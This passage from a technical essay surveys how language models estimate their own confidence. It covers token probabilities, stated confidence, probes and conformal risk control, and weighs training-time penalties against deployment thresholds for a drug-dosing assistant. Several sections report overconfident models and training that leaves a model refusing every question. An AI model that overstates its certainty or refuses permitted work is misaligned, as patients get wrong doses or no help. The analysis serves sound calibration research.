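The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time. These were multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. In free text, the probability of a single dose can be split among many phrasings, and token probabilities aren't available at all for many commercial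 models.

A developer can instead ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models scored worse than random guessing. Even a good Brier score is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence is accurate enough for high thresholds because, like the RLCR reward, the score barely changes when a model slightly overstates its confidence near 99%.

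A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong on unfamiliar problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model predicted a 62% chance of success on average and succeeded on 10%. On images from the life sciences, *VIALS* (2026) found that no model was right more than 30% of the time when it reported high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected wrong answers from six laboratories' models on questions with buried evidence. The models had stated more than 80% confidence in 72% of the answers marked wrong before adjudication, and in about 50% of those marked wrong under a provisional adjudicated scoring.

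Agreement between samples is a third signal. The best-known version, semantic entropy, groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. It misses errors that the assistant repeats in every sample, such as the same wrong dose. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such errors in a small Qwen model, whose correct and incorrect answers often both had an entropy of zero. Lei and colleagues found agreement even less useful on UtilityBench. With two small models, ranking answers by agreement changed UtilityAUC by between −0.015 and +0.002, while using token probabilities raised it by 0.011 to 0.068.

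The fourth option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and is trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence each capture only part of the information about confidence in the activations, which is a reason to expect a probe to work. Researchers usually measure such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether code will pass its tests before the model starts writing it.

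Phillips and colleagues found that the better signal depends on the model. On trivia questions, the probe scored 0.888 against semantic entropy's 0.844 for Qwen, but 0.813 against 0.884 for Llama. Combining a probe with an entropy signal usually worked best. With one model on biomedical questions, the entropy signals alone couldn't bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. The combination did better, but the strictest error target tested was 5%, and adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help on the hardest medical questions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe missed failures more often when the model lacked the ability to solve a problem than when it nearly succeeded.

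### Conformal risk control

Whatever signal the developer uses, they have to choose a cutoff for it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for choosing one that works even if the signal isn't a calibrated probability. For the drug example, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect $n$ questions that played no part in training, with known correct answers, from the same population as future questions.
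2. Run the assistant and record the confidence score of each draft.
3. For each possible cutoff $\lambda$, give a question a loss of 1 if the system would release a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Call the average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$.
4. Choose the lowest cutoff that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target and $B$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1. With a target of 1% and 999 questions, the developer picks the lowest cutoff that lets through at most nine wrong answers. The chance that the next question receives a wrong answer is then at most 1%. The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same population and is equally likely to have been any of the 1,000. The term with $B$ covers the case where the new question incurs the largest possible loss.

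The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular cutoff can exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on polyp images, with 1,000 images for calibration and a 10% limit on missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the limit.

The 1% target is also a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system releases 400 of the 999 answers and nine are wrong, it meets the target but scores 391 − 891 = −500. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods that instead control the error rate among released answers. Even then, as with the error target discussed earlier, some released answers may be well below the 99% threshold.

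Applying the procedure directly to the points, with +1 for each correct answer, would be simpler but would lose the guarantee. The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the cutoff becomes stricter, and a stricter cutoff can raise this loss by withholding correct answers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) discusses a repair that replaces each loss with the largest loss at that cutoff or any stricter one. In the drug example, the assistant declines every question at the strictest cutoff and scores 0, so the repair would erase the +1 for every correct answer and keep only the penalties.

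Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if an assistant is wrong on a share $\mu$ of questions, a filter must withhold at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of its answers to bring the error rate among released answers down to $\alpha$, whatever cutoff it uses. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% means withholding at least 4% of answers, and much more if the signal ranks answers poorly. On one set of open questions, where models were wrong 80% of the time, reaching a 10% error rate required withholding at least 78% of answers.

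### What the guarantee leaves out

A system can have a low average error rate and still be dangerous for a small group. If all the wrong doses go to the 5% of patients with poor kidney function, a system that meets a 1% target overall can be wrong for 20% of them. To protect these patients, the developer has to calibrate on them separately.

The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration set. Kotte calibrated the cutoff on one dataset and applied it to another. In the 16 transfers where the model's error rate was above the target, the system exceeded the target 14 times. Updating the cutoff as results came in didn't fix this. A monitor that received the correct answer to every question avoided false assurance, but only by certifying none of the 16 transfers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, across the models it calls decision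 models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%, which helps explain why transfer is so hard. A hospital that starts serving children or adds a new class of drug should therefore expect to calibrate again.

If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, the losses don't reflect how harmful each error is. The developer can assign larger losses to worse errors, but this increases $B$. To keep the average loss below 0.5 points per question, the formula requires at least 197 calibration questions if the worst error loses 99 points, and 1,997 if it loses 999, even when the filter lets no errors through. Someone also has to decide how bad each error is, because the procedure takes the losses as given.

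### Long answers

A reply about a new prescription may contain 20 separate claims. If each claim is 99% likely to be correct and errors are independent, 18% of such replies contain at least one error. For the whole reply to be 99% likely to be free of errors, each claim would have to be 99.95% likely to be correct.

A system can split a reply into claims, score each one, and remove or qualify those below a cutoff instead of withholding the whole reply. Conformal risk control fits this well because the loss is 1 if any false claim remains, and removing more claims can't increase it. But this loss doesn't count the harm from removing a claim. If the filter keeps "take 50 mg twice a day" and drops a less certain sentence about halving the dose in kidney disease, the remaining claims may be true for most patients but dangerous for those with kidney disease. Omissions made up most of the severe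 errors in the NOHARM test, so a medical system would have to treat a dose and its exceptions as one claim.

Scoring individual claims requires a confidence estimate for each one. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a calibration reward gave weak signals for these estimates, because sampled replies differed mainly in which claims they made. It instead used preference pairs with confidence corrected downwards for wrong claims and upwards for right ones. Pairwise data can therefore teach calibration if the pairs are built for that purpose.

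### Telling 98% from 99.5%

At a cost ratio of 99, releasing an answer that is 98% likely to be correct loses 1 point on average, while releasing one that is 99.5% likely to be correct gains half a point. The filter has to tell these two kinds of answer apart, and the developer needs enough data to confirm that it does.

The earlier requirement of about 300 error-free answers for a 1% limit (299, to be exact) applies here too. One error raises it to 473 answers, and two raise it to 628. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers in a row without an error. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 1,900 answers.

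The developer needs a separate sample for each group that matters. Finding 300 patients from a group that makes up 5% of users takes about 6,000 random cases. Even that sample measures only the average among released answers. To check that a score of 99% is accurate, the developer needs hundreds of cases with scores near 99%.

A small amount of overconfidence is enough to reverse the benefit. If a model is right 96% of the time when it states 99%, each of those answers scores

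$$0.96 - 0.04 \times 99 = -3.0$$

when the developer expected to break even. A thousand of them contain 40 wrong doses instead of 10.

Most released answers will be safer than those at the cutoff, so the effect on the whole system is smaller. Suppose an assistant gets 950 of 1,000 drug questions right and the signal has an AUROC of 0.88, close to that of the best probes above. Suppose also that the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width.

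| Release an answer if its true chance of being correct is above | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (release everything) | 1,000 | 50 | −4,000 |
| 96% | 725 | 8.3 | −103 |
| 99% | 415 | 1.7 | +245 |

With the right cutoff, a filter of this quality turns a harmful assistant into a useful one, although it withholds more than half the answers. If the developer aims for a 99% cutoff but overconfidence lowers it to 96% in practice, the system does worse than declining every question.

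### What preference training does to calibration

The GPT-4 measurements mentioned at the start come from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which doesn't show which part of post-training made calibration worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six recent open models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the typical gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. This comparison also combines several kinds of training. The paper did identify one cause that is easy to address. Models reported more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. A filter can therefore present the draft as somebody else's before asking for a confidence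 estimate.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, come closer to isolating the effect of preference training. They compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. The original model and the supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version with DPO added was not. The evidence is limited to one family of models, but overconfidence also rose between supervised fine-tuning and DPO in the four open recipes discussed earlier.

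Their theory also gives a reason. Pretraining penalises a model that puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right 60% of the time, because shifting some probability elsewhere would reduce the loss. Preference training doesn't correct this mismatch. Suppose a model answers 50 mg in 70% of samples and 5 mg in the rest, and 50 mg is right 70% of the time in such cases. If the reward model scores 50 mg just 1 point higher, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of 50 mg over 5 mg by about 22,000. The assistant then answers 50 mg almost every time, though that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

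Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that it increased overconfidence in mathematics. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that with GRPO, confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones as accuracy rose. This problem is more serious because a developer can correct overconfidence by rescaling the model's scores on held-out data, but rescaling can't restore a lost ranking. A new probe can sometimes restore it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy training badly weakened the Llama model's own signals, but a probe refitted afterwards worked nearly as well as before.

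Not all finished models are overconfident. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. A developer therefore has to measure the calibration of the specific model, and measure it again after every update.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The usual remedy for poor confidence estimates is to let a human decide. This changes the threshold, because the alternative to releasing an answer no longer scores 0. A pharmacist who is right 99.9% of the time scores +0.9 per question. If the pharmacist were free and immediately available, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. If the time and delay of each review subtract half a point, the threshold is 99.4%.

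In the illustration above, the 99% cutoff leaves 585 of the 1,000 questions for review, and there are rarely enough pharmacists to review that many. Lei and colleagues treat follow-up help as a shared budget and show that limiting it is equivalent to setting a fixed penalty for each unnecessary refusal. As help becomes scarcer, the penalty rises and the threshold for answering falls. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if every withheld question has to go to a person, but here the system can also decline to answer.

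If the pharmacists can review only 100 questions, the developer could lower the cutoff until only 100 need review. The system would then release 900 answers, about 21 of them wrong, for a total of roughly −1,080. If the developer instead keeps the 99% cutoff, sends 100 questions to the pharmacists and declines the other 485, the total is about +335. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a poor reason to release more answers, unless declining does serious harm, as it can in an emergency.

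Reviewers may also defer to the machine. About 8% of the drafts that reach the pharmacists are wrong, and most of those look plausible. If the pharmacists approve more than 12% of the wrong drafts, more than 1% of the reviewed answers will be wrong, and escalating will do more harm than declining. If they approve 20%, each review loses 0.65 points on average, before counting the pharmacist's time. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators accepted more than 40% of wrong answers even before RLHF. They were judging a different kind of question, but that rate is far above the 12% limit here.

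A developer can measure deference by mixing known errors into the review queue. With 100 planted errors, the estimated miss rate has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to tell a 5% miss rate from a 20% one. Having pharmacists look up the dose before they see the draft should reduce deference, but the review then takes about as long as answering the question without the assistant.

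## Which remedy suits which situation?

A developer who has settled on a cost ratio of 99 can use it during training, or train without it and use it only to decide which answers to release. In a simple case the two approaches agree. Gans shows this with two actions and two possible states of the world. In the drug example, the actions are answering and declining, and the states are that the drafted dose is right or wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that it is right. If training gives weight $w_1$ to right doses and $w_0$ to wrong ones, the score that minimises the loss is

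$$s(q) = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}$$

With weights of 1 and 99, a dose that is 99% likely to be right scores exactly 50%, and one that is 95% likely scores 16%. Answering when this score is above 50% therefore gives the same policy as training without weights and answering when the probability of being right is above 99%. Weighted preference pairs have the same threshold, $w/(1+w)$, for the same reason.

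The agreement depends on $q$ being equally informative in both cases. But a training loss affects which distinctions a model learns to make, so a model trained with weights may end up with different probabilities.

### How weights change what a model learns

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) separates learning how likely each outcome is from choosing what to report. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A model trained with errors weighted this way can keep its loss low by giving most X-rays a high score for pneumonia, which leaves less to gain from telling the X-rays apart.

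They trained networks on chest X-rays and two standard image datasets, usually giving one class 99 times the weight of the others. They also trained networks without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards, using a version of the formula above. The unweighted networks with adjusted predictions did better on average in all seven comparisons, even when judged by the weighted loss. Their loss was 7% lower for pneumonia, and between 1.4% and 27% lower across the seven. The benefit for final decisions was smaller, at about 6% for pneumonia and nothing for two other conditions. Without the adjustment, the unweighted networks did worse than the weighted ones.

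Weighting is sometimes less harmful than this. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gave each training example its own cost and found a clear benefit only on synthetic data. On real datasets, the differences were small and inconsistent.

Gans turns the finding into a general theorem. The model of training has two parts. More informative predictions reduce the loss, but they also require data, computing power and network capacity. Training therefore settles on a distribution of probabilities $Q$ that minimises

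$$\mathbb{E}[H(Q)] + C(Q)$$

Here $H(q)$ is the lowest possible average loss on answers that are right with probability $q$, and $C$ is the cost of learning. Spreading the probabilities out, so that some answers are near 100% and others much lower, reduces the first term and raises the second.

The theorem needs a diminishing-value condition, that the weighted $H$ minus the unweighted $H$ is convex. This means that switching to the weighted loss reduces the benefit of informative predictions, especially the most informative ones. Gans also assumes that one of the two trained models is at least as informative as the other in every respect. Under these conditions, weighted training pulls the learned probabilities towards their average. Because the payoff from the best decision is a convex function of $q$, this contraction can never help and may hurt, whatever the cost ratio.

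A threshold can't undo the damage, as the thousand drug questions show. A model that separates the 900 easy questions from the 100 hard ones can score +810 by answering only the easy ones. Suppose weighted training produces a model that puts 34 hard questions in the easy group and 34 easy ones in the hard group. Its answers are then right 98% of the time in the easy group and 67% in the hard group. Both figures are below 99%, so the best policy is to decline every question and score 0. Lowering the cutoff to answer the 98% group would score about −890, because that group includes the 34 hard questions.

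### The scale of the weights

The diminishing-value condition can fail for weights that developers commonly use. Gans proves that it holds for the standard logarithmic loss only if neither weight is above 1. For three pairs of weights with the same 99-to-1 ratio, the table shows the benefit, relative to unweighted training, of splitting a group of answers into slightly more and slightly less reliable ones. The figures follow from Gans's formula for the curvature of $H$.

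| Weights on right and wrong answers | Group 50% reliable | Group 95% reliable | Group 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 99 | 2.0 | 17 | 90 |
| 0.02 and 1.98 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| 1/99 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

All three pairs of weights imply a 99% threshold, but only the last satisfies the condition. The first reverses it, so weighting would make the model more informative. These are the same weights proposed earlier for preference pairs. Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the best score unchanged but makes fitting the data more important relative to limits on learning, such as a penalty on large parameters. Developers often offset that change by adjusting the learning rate, and Autor and colleagues rescaled their weights so that the weights' overall size wouldn't explain their results.

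With weights of 0.02 and 1.98, which average 1, the benefit is lower than in unweighted training below 99% reliability and higher above it. At a cost ratio of 99, the distinctions that matter most are close to 99%, so the theory doesn't settle which kind of training would make them better. A developer can find out by training both ways, calibrating both models and comparing

$$100 \times \mathbb{E}\big[\max(q - 0.99,\, 0)\big]$$

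on new questions. This is the average number of points per question with the correct threshold. Gans suggests comparing the same kind of average at many cutoffs to test for contraction. If each model is ahead at some cutoffs, contraction is the wrong explanation for the difference between them.

### When users can't apply a threshold

Keeping the costs out of training works only if somebody uses the resulting probabilities well. Gans cites a study in which radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the scores were well calibrated.

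To allow for this, Gans adds a penalty for attention that grows with the amount of information a user has to process. Suppose an ordinary probability score is worth 0.81 points per question but takes 0.5 points' worth of effort to interpret, while a score that already accounts for how serious each mistake is is worth only 0.7 but takes 0.1. After subtracting effort, the second score is better, by 0.6 points to 0.31. If the ordinary score took more than 0.81 points' worth of effort to interpret, users would do better to ignore it.

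This reversal happens only if users interpret the raw score themselves. If software applies the 99% cutoff and shows either a dose or a referral to a pharmacist, the user never has to interpret a probability, and the developer can still train without weights. Most assistants could work this way, so the reversal is a better argument for a simple interface than for weighted training.

### From two outcomes to open-ended text

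Gans treats RLHF as another way of building preferences into training. RLHF multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the drift penalty, as in the formula behind DPO. If the reward matches what users value and their priorities don't change, this reweighting can only raise the expected quality of responses.

Training an assistant for one user's cost ratio can make it less useful to another. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to answer or decline a question on which it is 95% reliable. At a cost ratio of 99, answering has an expected value of −4, so training with $\beta = 1$ cuts the chance of an answer from 50% to 1.8%. For a user with a ratio of 9, answering would have been worth 0.5, but the assistant now rarely drafts an answer for a filter to release. Gans calls this loss of options a capability tax. The comparison favors late selection because it assumes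 the selector knows each user's priorities and can choose from every response the original model could give. When there is time for only a few drafts, training may be the only practical way to get a good one.

Optimisation can also amplify a flaw in the reward. In Gans's example, a response that the original model gives 2% of the time has the highest reward but only a 40% chance of being acceptable. Average acceptability is 74% before optimisation and approaches 40% as $\beta$ approaches zero. However, it rises to 82% at $\beta = 0.1$ and drops below 74% only under extreme optimisation, when $\beta$ is less than about 0.008.

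The two-outcome theorem applies better to a filter than to the assistant itself. A filter judges a finished draft, so one probability of being acceptable may be enough to decide whether to show it. Once developers distinguish typos from lethal doses, one model may be better at spotting typos and another at spotting lethal doses, so neither is more informative in every respect. Gans extends the theorem to more than two outcomes by assuming that this doesn't happen, but considers that assumption implausible for whole passages of text. The theorem also assumes that what is being predicted stays fixed, whereas training an assistant changes its answers.

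Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested two approaches on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One trained a separate selector to predict which of the model's answers were right, and the other used reinforcement learning to teach the model itself when to abstain. The table gives average results on trivia questions over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

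| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Filter using the model's own calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | 28% to 46% | 22% to 31% |

The selector performed better and took less time to train, but it learned from about four times as many questions as the reinforcement learning runs. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of where the costs are applied. Applying costs in training can still help. For example, the penalty-10 mathematics model trained by Mohamadi and colleagues beat a threshold on stated confidence.

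### The remedies side by side

The table assumes that the developer sets each remedy for a cost ratio of 99.

| Remedy | Where 99 enters | What the developer must observe | If the true ratio is 9 or 999 | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted preference data | Weight on pairs in which a wrong answer loses | Which answers are wrong | Change the weight and retrain the reward model and assistant | The weights fade in long training, and each false alarm counts 99 times |
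| Risk-sensitive objective (CVaR) | Tail fraction $\alpha$, which is 0.06 if the learned penalty is 5 | The penalty that the reward model gives wrong answers | Change $\alpha$ to 0.6 or 0.006 and retrain | Errors that get a high reward, or that recur in every sample, stay out of the tail |
| Direct penalty | Points deducted for a wrong answer | Whether each training answer is right | Change the penalty and retrain | The penalty cancels during optimisation, or the model stops answering |
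| Deployment threshold | Cutoff for releasing a draft | A calibrated probability for each draft | Move the cutoff to 90% or 99.9% and test it again | Overconfidence lets unsafe answers through |

Assuming the wrong ratio does the same harm with any remedy that works as intended. At a 99% cutoff, the earlier filter with an AUROC of 0.88 released 415 of 1,000 answers, about 1.7 of them wrong. If the true ratio is 9, those answers score about +398, while a 90% cutoff would have scored +697. If the true ratio is 999, they score about −1,290, while a 99.9% cutoff would have released only 57 answers and scored +25.

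The remedies differ in how easily a developer can correct a badly chosen setting. Moving a cutoff is quick, but confirming an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error. Changing a training penalty usually means another training run. RLEC, from He and colleagues, avoids retraining by letting the prompt state the target, but it was trained only on targets up to 90%. Mohamadi and colleagues' results on logic puzzles show the effect of not retraining. The model trained with no penalty averaged 0.84 points when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when each error lost 20 points.

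*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains why direct penalties can produce a model that refuses everything. If a model answers nearly every question and loses points on average, training makes it less likely to answer questions in general. When it answers with probability $a$, the size of each update is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 1%. The effect of the drift penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the model can relearn to give the answers worth giving, but that may take extremely long.

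Every remedy still requires examples. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies how far a system that learns from a limited number of examples can fall short of a perfect score in the worst case. At a 99% threshold, where an error counts 100 times as much as an abstention, allowing the system to abstain can reduce that shortfall by at most a factor of 50.

### Three cases

When a reference book settles the correct dose and the cost ratio is known to be 99, a program that can look up the dose is best used at deployment, to check each draft before the user sees it. If 95% of drafts are right, a check that catches 81% of the wrong ones and passes all the right ones raises the accuracy of released answers to 99%. False alarms do little harm at deployment, where rejecting 1% of correct doses loses about 0.01 points per question. In training, with a penalty of 99, the same false alarms would be enough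 to stop the assistant from answering at all.

When the answers are available only during training, as with exam questions, the safer default is to train for accuracy and filter the results. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this gave lower average error rates than TruthRL. If how much worse some mistakes are than others is unlikely to change, a developer can also train with the penalty and keep whichever version scores better on new questions.

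Medical advice with hidden errors is a harder case. Weighted preferences and risk-sensitive training both depend on labels or rewards that miss many of these errors, so the developer should first pay for better labels, for example by having specialists check drafts against patients' records. Imperfect labels are still useful for setting a confidence cutoff. If specialists miss 36% of wrong answers at every level of confidence, answers at the cutoff lose only about 0.6 points each. The loss would be larger if specialists mostly missed the errors that the assistant stated most confidently.

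The labels should come from the kinds of patients and questions the assistant will encounter. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* moved its selector to a second set of factual questions, where 43% of the released answers were wrong and the selector scored below always abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also found that a filter calibrated on one set of trivia questions could do worse on another set than always abstaining would. In a separate test at a 75% threshold, its filter lost points when calibrated on 100 labelled questions and gained slightly with 200. A 99% threshold would need many more labelled questions.

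Declining to answer isn't a safe default for questions about symptoms, so the system has to compare every response it could give, including "go to the emergency department now if this check goes badly". A filter can choose that response only if the assistant has drafted it. Training therefore still matters, even if the system accounts for how harmful each mistake would be at deployment, because the assistant must learn to write useful conditional advice.

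A general assistant's mistakes harm some users more than others. Suppose half the people who ask a question are patients with a ratio of 99, and half are pharmacists who will check the dose and have a ratio of 9. The assistant is 97% likely to be right. Answering is worth +0.70 to a pharmacist and −2.0 to a patient, so a filter with two cutoffs answers only the pharmacists and gains an average of 0.35 points per question. An assistant that can't tell the groups apart should use the average ratio of 54, which gives a threshold of 98.2%, and decline every time. Deployment thresholds suit this case best because one set of probabilities can be used for both groups.

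The assistant has to find out who is asking, and some patients may say they are pharmacists. When the assistant is 97% confident in its answer, answering self-declared pharmacists is worthwhile if fewer than about 26% of them are really patients. If the drug is dangerous enough that the ratio for patients is 999, the limit falls to about 2%.

### Combining remedies

A developer can combine training and filtering, using a moderate penalty to teach an assistant to say that it doesn't know, then a filter to reach 99% accuracy. The smaller RLEC model reached 81% accuracy at a 90% target. To raise that to 99%, a filter would have to withhold at least 18% of the model's answers, and more if some of those were correct. The penalty may change how well the filter's signal ranks answers, so the developer has to fit and calibrate the filter after training.

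Combining remedies can also count the same cost twice. Suppose a developer trains a scorer with weights of 1 and 99, then releases only answers that score above 99%. By the formula for $s(q)$, an answer reaches that score only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > 99 \times 99 = 9{,}801$$

so it must be more than 99.99% likely to be right. The developer should either use a cutoff of 50% on the weighted score or convert the score back to a probability before applying 99%.

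The order matters when one model passes questions to another. Mohamadi and colleagues' sequence of increasingly bold models did better without the boldest, giving wrong answers to 6.9% of the mathematics problems instead of 10.0%. At a cost ratio of 99, the shorter sequence would still lose about 5.9 points per problem, compared with 2.1 for the most cautious model alone. A question that a cautious model declines should go to a better-informed source, such as a reference book or a pharmacist, rather than to a model that is only more willing to guess.
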